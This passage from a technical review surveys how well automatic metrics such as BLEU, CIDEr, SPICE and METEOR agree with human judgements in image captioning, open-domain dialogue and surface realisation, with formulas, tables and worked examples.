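ROUGE-SU4 counts single words and pairs of words that may have a few others between them. Smoothing keeps BLEU from giving many single sentences a score of zero. Most captioning papers had reported BLEU for single words, usually without the brevity penalty. Elliott and Keller advised developers to stop using this single-word score as a target. The metrics ranked in the same order on both data sets, which supports that advice, but every correlation fell by more than half on the machine-generated descriptions.

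Elliott and Keller suggest that the fall might be due to the smaller sample or to the descriptions being written by a computer. Sample size is an unlikely cause, because a correlation based on 2,040 marks is uncertain by only a few hundredths, and METEOR's fell by 0.29. The origin of the captions is a better explanation. The Flickr8K pool included the captions that people had written for the test photographs, and a system that found one of these got a perfect metric score and usually a high mark. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) later removed 158 such captions from the data, and every metric's correlation went down.

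Flickr8K also has many very poor captions. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of its expert ratings are the lowest possible score. Across the human-judgement data sets the paper examined, most of a modern metric's reported correlation comes from spotting obvious mismatches, and the rest comes from ranking the remaining captions. A caption about a sled race under a photograph of a swimming pool will share few words with the references, so even a crude metric can give it a low score. A program that describes what is in the picture probably makes fewer such mistakes, so the metrics would have to make finer distinctions between its captions. This explanation is a guess, because the two data sets also differ in their photographs, raters and number of references.

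The machine-generated descriptions were also rated for grammaticality. Reiter and Belz had found that metric scores for weather forecasts correlated with readers' ratings of clarity but not of accuracy. Elliott and Keller instead found weak but significant correlations with correctness, and none that were significant with grammaticality. They suggest that the tasks differ, or that the weather study's ratings were steadier because it used 30 judges for a few hundred texts, rather than a few judges for each of thousands. The level of comparison may matter as much, since Reiter and Belz correlated averages over whole systems.

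### CIDEr and the typical caption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2015) designed CIDEr specifically for image captions. They argued that the caption people prefer often differs from the one most similar to what people write, and they chose to measure similarity. CIDEr compares a caption with what most people say about the picture and gives more weight to informative words.

The metric first reduces words to their stems. It then gives each n-gram ω in a sentence s a weight, where h(ω, s) is the number of times ω occurs in s and |I| is the number of images in the data set:

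$$g_\omega(s) = \frac{h(\omega,s)}{\sum_{\omega'} h(\omega',s)} \cdot \log\frac{|I|}{\text{number of images with } \omega \text{ in any reference}}$$

In a set of 1,000 images, a word found in the references for every image has a weight of zero, because log 1 is 0. A word found for 500 images has a logarithm of 0.7, and a word found for five has 5.3, so matching "frisbee" counts for far more than matching "man". The weights of all n-grams of length n form a vector $g^n(s)$. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between the caption's vector and each reference's vector, and averages it over the m references:

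$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The final score is the mean of these values for lengths one to four. METEOR, by contrast, uses only the best-matching reference.

To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs (PASCAL-50S) and 500 clip-art scenes (ABSTRACT-50S). Crowd workers saw one reference and two candidate captions, and picked the candidate more similar to the reference. The researchers repeated this for 48 references and took the candidate picked most often as the human choice. With all 48 references, CIDEr matched the human choice for 84% of pairs in both collections.

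Accuracy varied widely with the kind of captions being compared. When one caption belonged to another photograph, CIDEr and METEOR were both right more than 99% of the time. When both captions were machine-written and described the same photograph, CIDEr was right in 72% of cases and METEOR in 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. METEOR was better at distinguishing human captions from machine ones, with 96% accuracy to CIDEr's 92%. It was also more accurate overall on the photographs when the metrics had only five reference captions, the usual number at the time.

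Extra references did not help every metric. In a pilot study with up to 100 references, single-word BLEU eventually became less accurate as references were added. Vedantam and colleagues explain that BLEU credits a word if any reference contains it, so a larger set of references gives a caption more chances to match a poor one.

The workers never saw the pictures, so these results show that CIDEr can predict how similar a caption is to reference captions, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict whether a caption is accurate or useful. On Flickr8K, where the judges saw the pictures, CIDEr's Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.58, slightly above METEOR's 0.56.

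### The COCO challenge of 2015

A public competition soon allowed a large-scale comparison of metrics with human raters. Teams sent captions for the COCO test images to a server that computed BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr-D, a version of CIDEr that is harder to cheat by repeating words. The organisers also entered a human baseline, consisting of one extra caption they had collected for each image. Crowd workers then judged the baseline and the 15 most promising submissions.

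*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports both the metric scores and the human ratings, in which its system, entered for Google, tied for first among the systems. With five references per image, the leading submission scored 0.943 on CIDEr-D and 0.309 on BLEU up to four words. The human captions scored 0.854 and 0.217 and came eighth by CIDEr-D. However, the raters judged only 27% of Google's captions to be as good as a human caption or better, compared with 64% of the human captions. They took 32% of Google's captions for human writing, compared with 68% of the human captions.

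The contradiction remained with 40 references. Humans still ranked 13th of 16 on BLEU, 11th on ROUGE, sixth on CIDEr-D and third on METEOR. Yet the metrics agreed closely with one another, with a correlation of 0.98 between METEOR and CIDEr-D. Agreement between two metrics is therefore weak evidence that either is valid, since both can have the same fault.

The systems may have scored higher because they wrote typical captions. An early version of Google's system repeated a training caption 80% of the time, and the team later chose settings that raised its CIDEr score. A stock sentence has a good chance of overlapping with some reference, while a person who mentions something unusual gets no credit for it. The metrics had a similar bias on the wind forecasts, where they favoured the forecasters' habitual "later".

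Vinyals and colleagues maintain that higher metric scores generally meant a better captioning system. That may be true for comparisons between systems, but it did not hold when the researchers compared systems with people.

### SPICE and the content of a caption

Anderson and colleagues blamed the contradiction on metrics that count shared word sequences. They compare "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" with "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". With the first caption as the reference, the second has a BLEU score of 0.42 because both contain "standing on top of a". Two captions of the same kitchen photograph, one describing a metal pot of "diced veggies" and the other a pan of "chopped vegetables", share no words and score zero.

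Their metric, SPICE, compares the claims that captions make. A parser works out the grammar of each sentence, and a set of rules turns the result into a scene graph, a diagram of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The caption about the girl yields six claims: there is a girl, there is a court, the girl is young, the girl is standing, the court is for tennis, and the girl is on top of the court. SPICE pools the claims of all references and counts those that the candidate matches, accepting synonyms listed in WordNet, a dictionary database. If P is the share of the candidate's claims that match and R the share of the references' claims that it covers, then

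$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Against the single reference about the tennis court, "A young girl standing" scores 0.67, because all three of its claims are correct and they cover three of the reference's six. The giraffe caption scores zero, because a relation or attribute does not count when it belongs to the wrong object. The metric does not check fluency.

Anderson and colleagues tested it on the 15 challenge entries and the human baseline. The table gives system-level Pearson correlations with three of the human measures.

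| Metric | Share judged as good as a human caption | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The metrics differ much less on correctness than on overall quality. This may be because systems with more detailed captions tended to get lower BLEU and ROUGE scores (see the "Detail" column), much as SumTime's extra detail about the wind had counted against it. Only SPICE correlated positively with detail, though with 16 entries the correlation just missed statistical significance.

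SPICE's lead in overall quality may be partly due to the human captions. Raters scored these far above every machine's captions, and SPICE was the only metric to rank them first. Such a gap can inflate a Pearson correlation, as in BLEU's original study. But SPICE was also the only metric to identify the five best machine entries, so the human captions do not entirely explain its advantage.

SPICE's advantage almost disappeared for single captions. On Flickr8K, its Kendall correlation with expert ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.42 for METEOR, while the experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.73. Developers had some reason to switch to SPICE for choosing between systems, but would have gained very little by using it to filter individual captions.

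### The best metric changes with the test

Kilickaya and colleagues compared these metrics on data from several sources and added Word Mover's Distance (WMD), which other researchers had devised for comparing documents. WMD represents each word as a point in a space where words with related meanings lie close together. It drops very common words such as "the", then finds the smallest total distance needed to move the remaining words of one caption onto those of the other. The total weights each word's distance by its share of the caption. The researchers converted this total into a similarity score, so that higher values are better.

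They began with small changes to one caption. The reference described a man in a red life jacket who "is sitting in a canoe on a lake". The candidate was "a man wearing a life jacket is in a small boat on a lake".

| Candidate | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE | CIDEr | SPICE | WMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 2.19 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| "guy" and "vest" for "man" and "jacket" | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
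| "at sunset" added | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.01 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Phrase about the boat moved to the front | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

A perfect match scores 10 on CIDEr and 1 on the others. Replacing two words with synonyms lowered every score and reduced SPICE to zero, even though SPICE is meant to accept synonyms. Kilickaya and colleagues suspect a parsing error or a failure in synonym matching. Moving a phrase lowered BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr but did not change SPICE or WMD. Adding "at sunset" barely changed any score. None of these metrics uses the photograph, so the scores would be the same whether it showed a sunset or midday.

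The larger tests used human ratings, choices between captions and deliberately altered captions. COMPOSITE contains ratings of correctness and thoroughness for 11,985 captions, some written by people and the rest generated by two captioning systems. The distraction test used 15,548 pairs of captions, and in each pair a metric had to score the correct caption above the wrong one. Some wrong captions were made by replacing the person or scene in the correct caption with a random one, as in a man in a small boat "on takeoff". Others were real captions, written for different photographs, that shared a person or scene with the correct caption. The first two rows below are Spearman correlations, and the others are shares of correct choices.

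| Test | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE | WMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K marks | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | **0.64** | 0.60 |
| COMPOSITE marks | 0.38 | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| PASCAL-50S pairs | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | **0.84** |
| ABSTRACT-50S pairs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | **0.86** | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Distraction test | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 | **0.83** |

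No metric led on more than two of the five tests. METEOR was best on COMPOSITE but worst on the clip-art pairs, and SPICE was best on Flickr8K but worst on the distraction test. When the wrong caption had a random scene, SPICE scored the correct caption higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 83% for CIDEr.

Even on a single data set, which metric ranked highest could depend on the correlation coefficient used. On COMPOSITE, WMD had the highest Pearson correlation (0.43), METEOR the highest Spearman correlation (0.44) and SPICE the highest Kendall correlation (0.34).

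SPICE's lead on Flickr8K may be due to the dataset's many mismatched captions. Kilickaya and colleagues observed that SPICE identified irrelevant captions remarkably well but could not effectively separate bad captions from somewhat better ones. On COMPOSITE, where SPICE had no such lead, Zhang and colleagues found that only 28% of the marks were the lowest score.

Many of the gaps in the table are small, so a researcher needs to know whether they could be due to chance. Two metrics' correlations with the same human marks are not independent, because the metrics also correlate with each other. Kilickaya and colleagues used the Williams test, which allows for this. Let a and b be the two metrics' correlations with the human marks, c their correlation with each other, and n the number of items:

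$$t = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+c)}{\dfrac{2K(n-1)}{n-3}+\dfrac{(a+b)^2(1-c)^3}{4}}}$$

$$K = 1+2abc-a^2-b^2-c^2$$

Suppose two metrics correlate at 0.69 and 0.68 with marks for 5,822 captions. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, t is 2.4, which is above the threshold of about 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. If they correlate at only 0.5, t is 1.2 and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Similar metrics make much the same errors, so a small but consistent difference between them is easier to detect.

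Every pair of metrics differed significantly in this test. But with thousands of captions, a difference can be statistically significant and too small to matter to a developer. Kilickaya and colleagues took the significant differences as a sign that the metrics could complement one another, and tried every combination. The best combination, of WMD, SPICE and METEOR, raised the Spearman correlation from SPICE's 0.64 to 0.66 on Flickr8K and from 0.42 to 0.45 on COMPOSITE. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the combination using the same data.

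### Damaged captions, 2022

*Are metrics measuring what they should?* (González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) later re-examined the metrics without human raters. It took human captions for 5,000 COCO images and damaged them by known amounts. One test replaced a quarter or half of the words with random ones, and used a caption from another image as the worst case. The other kept the words but shuffled a quarter, half or all of them. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking of the captions and the intended ranking.

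| Metric | Words replaced | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| METEOR | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| CIDEr | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| SPICE | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| CLIPScore with references | 0.81 | 0.28 |

BERTScore uses a language model to compare words in their contexts, and CLIPScore uses a neural network to compare the caption with the picture itself. Each did best on one kind of damage and clearly worse on the other. BLEU's low figures with longer sequences are unsurprising, because replacing one word can break four of the few four-word sequences in a caption.

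The test's intended order is open to question. It counted as an error BERTScore's ranking of fluent captions of the wrong picture above captions with half their words replaced, but human raters might consider both useless. Random substitutions also differ from the errors of real systems, so these figures cannot replace a validation study.

González-Chávez and colleagues also scored real systems, including M²-Transformer, which had been trained with CIDEr scores as the reward. It beat ConvCap on CIDEr by 1.31 to 1.17 but scored slightly lower on BERTScore. The researchers found that many of M²-Transformer's captions looked incomplete, and they suspected that training for a high CIDEr score was the cause.

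## Word-overlap metrics in open-domain dialogue, 2015 to 2019

Researchers scored chat programs with BLEU, a translation metric, largely because the early programs were translation systems. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan, in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, used statistical translation software to turn a Twitter post into a reply. They found this harder than translating between languages, partly because a post has a wider range of possible replies. Each post in the data came with a reply that somebody had sent, which served as the reference text. BLEU scores against that one reply agreed with raters' preferences in four of five comparisons between programs.

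The neural networks that followed were also scored with BLEU. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) warned that the set of reasonable replies is "potentially vast and extremely diverse". They therefore searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for similar ones and added the replies that raters judged suitable as references, for an average of 3.58 per message. Even so, when they scored human replies against the remaining references, BLEU was only 0.061, compared with 0.032 for a translation-based program and 0.003 for random replies. For comparison, the worst translation program in BLEU's original study scored 0.053 with two references.

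BLEU still agreed with human preferences in all seven of their comparisons between systems. But most of these systems chose from the same lists of candidate replies, so the result may not extend to systems that work differently. Most later researchers used only the recorded reply as a reference. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports that BLEU and ROUGE "remain widely used in dialogue evaluation".

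### A good reply with no matching words

Suppose somebody asks "Why don't we go see a movie?" and the recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." One program accepts the invitation and another produces nonsense:

| Reply | Words found in the reference | BLEU, sequences up to two words |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| "Nah, I hate that stuff, do something about the smell." | 7 of 10 | 0.62 |

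The nonsensical reply shares seven of its ten words and five of its nine word pairs with the reference, so it scores √(7/10 × 5/9), or about 0.62. The sensible reply scores zero because it says yes where the reference says no. Two correct translations of a sentence, or two correct captions of a photograph, can't contradict each other like this.

The metrics also ignore the message that the reply answers. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, point out that "Nah, let's do something active" and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" both answer an invitation to a movie, but only the second would answer "Have you heard of any good movies recently?" A metric that compares only the two replies gives the same score in both conversations.

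### The experiment by Liu and colleagues

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared metric scores with human ratings on casual chat from Twitter and on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help one another with technical problems.

The researchers took 20 conversations from each data set and collected five replies to each. One was a random line from elsewhere in the test data, and a person wrote another. Two came from programs that choose an existing reply from a collection: TF-IDF, which matches text by shared words and gives rare words more weight, and the Dual Encoder, which uses neural networks to estimate how likely a reply is to be the real one. The researchers removed the real reply from the collection before running these two programs. The fifth reply came from HRED, a neural network that composes a new reply word by word.

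Twenty-five volunteers from the researchers' computer science department rated the replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest. Among the other 23, the median Cohen's kappa between two raters was about 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Average ratings were much more consistent: when the researchers split the raters randomly into two groups, the groups' average scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 on both data sets.

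### Metrics that compare word vectors

Besides BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, Liu and colleagues tested three metrics that can give credit for related words. Like Word Mover's Distance, these use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that a program learns for each word from the words around it. The three metrics measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

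Greedy matching takes each word of the reference r, finds the most similar word in the reply s and averages these similarities. If $e_w$ is the vector of word w and |r| the number of words in r, then

$$G(r,s) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r}\max_{v \in s}\cos(e_w, e_v)$$

The metric then does the same from the reply to the reference, and the final score is the mean of G(r,s) and G(s,r).

The other two metrics first make a single vector for each sentence, then take the cosine between the reply's vector and the reference's. Embedding average uses the mean of the word vectors. Vector extrema keeps, for each position, the value furthest from zero among the word vectors. For a sentence of two words with vectors (0.1, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.3), the average is (0.35, −0.25) and the extrema vector is (0.6, −0.8). The idea behind vector extrema is that common words occur in many contexts and therefore have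 vectors near zero, so the informative words determine the result.

### Very weak agreement on Twitter, none on Ubuntu

The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human ratings. Its middle column is a correction that Lowe and colleagues published a year later. Every line in the original Twitter data began with a marker showing who was speaking, left over from preparing the text for HRED. The markers had nothing to do with the content of the tweets, but they helped create matching word pairs. Lowe and colleagues removed them and recalculated the BLEU and ROUGE scores.

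| Metric | Twitter | Twitter, markers removed | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| BLEU, up to two words | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | | 0.06 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | | 0.09 |

No metric had a significant correlation on Ubuntu or in the corrected Twitter figures. The original paper therefore overstated BLEU's performance. BLEU scores for sequences of up to four words were almost uninformative in any case, because only four replies scored above a billionth and the rest of the variation came from smoothing.

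Liu and colleagues also found that BLEU depended on how close a reply was in length to its reference. The average single-word BLEU score was 0.17 when the two differed by no more than about six words, and 0.10 when they differed by more. Human ratings of the two groups were nearly the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

Embedding metrics, which compare word vectors, did not solve the problem, because a good reply need not resemble the reference in meaning. Liu and colleagues suggest that these metrics mostly measure whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference. In one Twitter conversation, somebody who had "never felt more sad" offered to explain why. The recorded reply was that the other person had all day to listen, "and youre welcome". The metrics gave a high score to "i know, i 'm just so happy for you", which the raters rated poorly. The researchers think the high score came from the shared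 "i" and the closeness of "happy" and "welcome". More advanced vectors have the same problem. *MPCEval* (2026) describes a case from a group conversation where BERTScore, which compares words in context, gave a coherent reply a low score because it differed from the only reference.

The embedding metrics nevertheless gave the programs clearly different scores. On Ubuntu, embedding average gave HRED 0.58 and a simpler neural network 0.13, a difference far beyond the margin of error. Such a difference shows only that the two programs' replies differ in something the metric measures, which may not be quality. Without the human ratings, a developer could easily have taken it as evidence that the metric worked.

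### How far the result can be trusted

Each correlation is based on only 100 replies, so it is uncertain by about ±0.2. On Ubuntu, the plausible range for BLEU with sequences of up to two words is −0.16 to 0.23. This range rules out a strong correlation, but the study cannot show that the metrics are completely useless on Ubuntu or that they do worse there than on Twitter. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because replies to the same message are not independent.

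A much larger test on Twitter gave similar results. Lowe and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 4,104 replies from three programs and from people. BLEU with sequences of up to two words had a Spearman correlation of 0.04 with the ratings, ROUGE 0.06 and METEOR 0.02. Each reply had only one rating, and noisy ratings lower any correlation, but noise cannot be the main reason for these results because ADEM, a metric the researchers trained on part of the ratings, reached 0.43 on the held-out replies. BLEU and ROUGE both gave low scores to 146 of the 237 held-out replies that people rated 4 or 5.

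The Ubuntu raters may have lacked the expertise to judge whether a technical answer would work, which can determine whether it is appropriate. Lowe and colleagues chose Twitter for their larger test partly because crowd workers could judge it without technical knowledge. Liu and colleagues' volunteers were better able to judge the Ubuntu answers than most people, and they agreed with one another, but they could have shared a preference for answers that merely sounded right. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the correlations were low because correct answers contain specific technical terms that the programs rarely produced.

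A more important limitation is that Liu and colleagues correlated scores for single replies, while developers mostly used BLEU to compare whole systems. In translation, segment-level correlations were much lower than system-level ones. Lowe and colleagues calculated system-level correlations for dialogue, which were 0.31 for BLEU using word sequences of up to two words and −0.54 using sequences of up to four, but they had only four sources of replies, so these figures are almost uninformative. There is strong evidence against using the metrics on single replies but little evidence on using them to compare systems, and some of that, from Sordoni and colleagues, is more favourable.

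### Dialogue with a fixed task

If these metrics fail because good replies vary so much, they should do better where replies vary less. Liu and colleagues expected this of programs that put a prepared message into words, but noted that it still had to be tested. Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, using conversations about finding restaurants. The task is essentially surface realisation from specifications such as "inform (food = Chinese)".

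The researchers used two data sets, DSTC2 with one reference per specification and Restaurants with two. For 20 specifications from each, people rated the reference sentence and the outputs of four programs. The researchers dropped the ratings of 7 of the 18 raters because of low agreement.

| Metric | DSTC2, Spearman | DSTC2, Pearson | Restaurants, Spearman | Restaurants, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
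| BLEU, up to two words | −0.32 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the metrics agree with people better in task-oriented dialogue than in open-domain dialogue, and recommend METEOR over BLEU. They attribute BLEU's negative correlation on DSTC2 to the single reference. That cannot be the whole explanation, because METEOR and ROUGE used the same reference and correlated positively. Most sentences received the highest possible mark, so the rankings depended on small differences among good sentences, while a few bad sentences could produce a high Pearson correlation.

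The comparison with open-domain dialogue is consistent with the idea that variety causes the failure, but gives it only modest support. With samples of 100, METEOR's correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 are not reliably higher than its 0.19 on Twitter. ROUGE's improvement over the corrected Twitter figure of −0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance. But one in five of the sentences that Sharma and colleagues' raters judged was itself a reference and automatically had a perfect metric score. This probably inflated the correlations, as it had in Cahill's ranking task with German sentences.

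### More references for the same conversations

Adding references tests the idea more directly, because everything else can stay the same, but references are hard to get. In *deltaBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) doubted that hired writers were suitable for something as subjective as conversation, so they collected replies from similar Twitter exchanges instead. Five crowd workers rated how well each reply fitted its new conversation. The researchers converted the ratings to weights between −1 and 1 and kept the bad replies as well as the good ones.

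Their metric, deltaBLEU, changes BLEU's precision so that a match earns the weight of the best reference containing it. Let $h_i$ be the program's reply to message i, $r_{ij}$ the references for that message and $w_{ij}$ their weights. If $\#_g(h_i)$ is how often the n-gram g occurs in the reply, and $\#_g(h_i,r_{ij})$ is the same count clipped to the number of times g occurs in the reference, then

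$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{g \in h_i} \max_{j:\,g \in r_{ij}} \{w_{ij}\,\#_g(h_i, r_{ij})\}}{\sum_i \sum_{g \in h_i} \max_j \{w_{ij}\,\#_g(h_i)\}}$$

One message in the deltaBLEU data was "play in the rain", sent to somebody who had called thunder scary. The original reply, which began "haha i love listening to thunder!", had a weight of 0.9. Two borrowed replies, "i'm scared of the thunder" and "ohh i love that song", had weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If a program answered "scared of that song", every word would match some reference, so BLEU's single-word precision would be 1. In deltaBLEU, "scared" and "of" would count for 0.5 each, and "that" and "song" for −0.2 each. Their total, 0.6, is divided by the highest possible total, 4 × 0.9, to give a score of 0.17.

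Galley and colleagues tested the metric on seven programs. For each set of 100 messages, they compared the difference between two programs' metric scores with the difference between their average human ratings. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| References | BLEU | deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Replies with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All replies, good and bad | 0.32 | 0.48 |

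More references helped both metrics, but BLEU got slightly worse when bad references were included, because it gives every reference equal weight. These figures are not comparable with Liu and colleagues', which are for single replies. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers had selected messages whose original replies raters liked, and one of the programs answered at random. Under these conditions, a correlation of 0.48 is an improvement, but it hardly solves the problem, and every new test set would need its own rated references.

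In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) hired crowd workers to write four more replies for each of 6,740 points in the conversations of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues. Other workers judged 92% of a sample of these replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. For 100 of the conversations, the researchers collected ratings of replies written by four programs and a person, then scored the same replies against one reference and against the closest of five.

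| Metric | Spearman, one reference | Spearman, five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two words | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

This is the best evidence that variety among valid replies causes some of the disagreement between metrics and raters. The replies, raters and metrics were the same in both columns, and every correlation rose with the extra references. In one conversation, a customer asked for the check and a program answered "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you." Raters gave this answer full marks. BLEU scored it 0.03 against the recorded reply, "ok, how was everything ?", but 0.33 with the extra references, which included "i 'll be right back with it."

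The extra references also corrected a ranking error like the one in the COCO caption challenge. With one reference, BLEU scored human replies below those of three of the four programs. With five, human replies scored 0.164 and the best program's replies scored 0.106. Greedy matching and vector extrema still scored one program's replies slightly above the human ones.

Even with five references, though, no correlation in the table reaches 0.3. Gupta and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at around eight references, and concluded that four to eight cover the possible replies well enough. But the curve could also look nearly flat while most of the unusual good replies were still missing. By the calculation that Chen and colleagues applied to words in captions, a reply that one person in 50 would give is missing from five references 90% of the time and from eight 85% of the time. Gupta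 and colleagues themselves observe that "What did you do yesterday?" needs more references than "Would you like to dance?"

References may be more useful for evaluation when the request says more about what the answer should contain. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU on answers to users' instructions, with references written by language models. BLEU agreed with human preferences nearly as well as reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict such preferences, and its agreement improved with more references. Because the test used instructions rather than small talk, it does not show that BLEU is valid for chat.

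Missing references explain why good replies get low scores, but metrics can also give bad replies high scores. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested metrics on the easy task of distinguishing replies written for a conversation from replies taken at random from other conversations. With one reference, BLEU for sequences of up to two words was right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With four references it was right 69% of the time, while embedding average improved only from 61% to about 62%. Many random replies still scored as high as relevant ones, probably because everyday sentences share so many common words.

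## Neural surface realisation and dependence on data set and system, 2017 to 2020

Surface realisation should suit word-overlap metrics better than chat does, but by 2017 the task had changed. The realisers that Espinosa and colleagues tested in 2010 had worked from a full grammatical analysis of each sentence. Newer programs, many of them neural networks, started from a short meaning representation, which lists a few facts and an intention. One input from a hotel search was:

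`inform(name = the donatello, hasinternet = yes)`

A program turned this into "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and raters gave the sentence full marks. Only three of its eleven words and one of its ten word pairs occur in the human reference, "the donatello has internet", so its BLEU score for sequences of up to two words is √(3/11 × 1/10), or 0.17.

The programs learned from inputs paired with sentences written by people, without anyone marking which words expressed which fact. They could produce ungrammatical sentences, which hand-written grammars rarely did.

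### Three programs and 21 metrics

The hotel sentence comes from *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), for which Novikova, Dušek and colleagues collected 2,460 outputs from three programs. RNNLG is a neural network that keeps track of which facts it has already expressed. TGen learns to plan a sentence as a grammatical tree, then uses hand-written rules to put it into words. LOLS learns by imitation, with BLEU and ROUGE scores as part of its training signal.

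The study also used three data sets. BAGEL has 202 inputs about restaurants in Cambridge, with two references each. SFRest and SFHotel cover restaurants and hotels in San Francisco and have 5.35 references per input on average. The researchers compared TGen with LOLS on BAGEL, and RNNLG with LOLS on SFRest and SFHotel, so no data set had outputs from all three programs.

Crowd workers saw the input with two outputs side by side and rated each from 1 to 6 on three criteria. Informativeness meant giving all the useful information in the input, naturalness meant that a native speaker could have produced the sentence, and quality covered grammar and fluency. Three workers rated each output, and the researchers used the median rating. Agreement between workers was moderate (intraclass correlation 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement).

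Most of the word-based metrics were familiar, such as BLEU, METEOR, TER and CIDEr. The researchers added a semantic similarity score, which compares the output with the input, and grammar-based metrics, which need no reference. The grammar-based metrics included sentence length, Flesch reading ease, the number of misspellings and an automatic parser's score, which tends to be better for grammatical sentences.

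The table shows the strongest Spearman correlation with the ratings of single outputs, ignoring its sign. In each cell, the first figure is for the best word-based metric and the second for the best grammar-based one.

| Data set and program | Informativeness | Naturalness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, TGen | 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| BAGEL, LOLS | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.31 |
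| SFHotel, RNNLG | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.16 |
| SFHotel, LOLS | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.17 |
| SFRest, RNNLG | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.11 |
| SFRest, LOLS | 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 0.16 |

These figures are low, and they make the metrics look better than they are, because each is the best of several. Random numbers, which the researchers included as a check, correlated with the ratings at up to 0.09. For RNNLG's hotel sentences, the best metric's correlation with the informativeness ratings was no higher than that.

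Grammar-based metrics usually did better than other metrics on naturalness and quality. But they don't use the input, so a system could score well by producing fluent sentences unrelated to it.

### The same metrics on different programs and data

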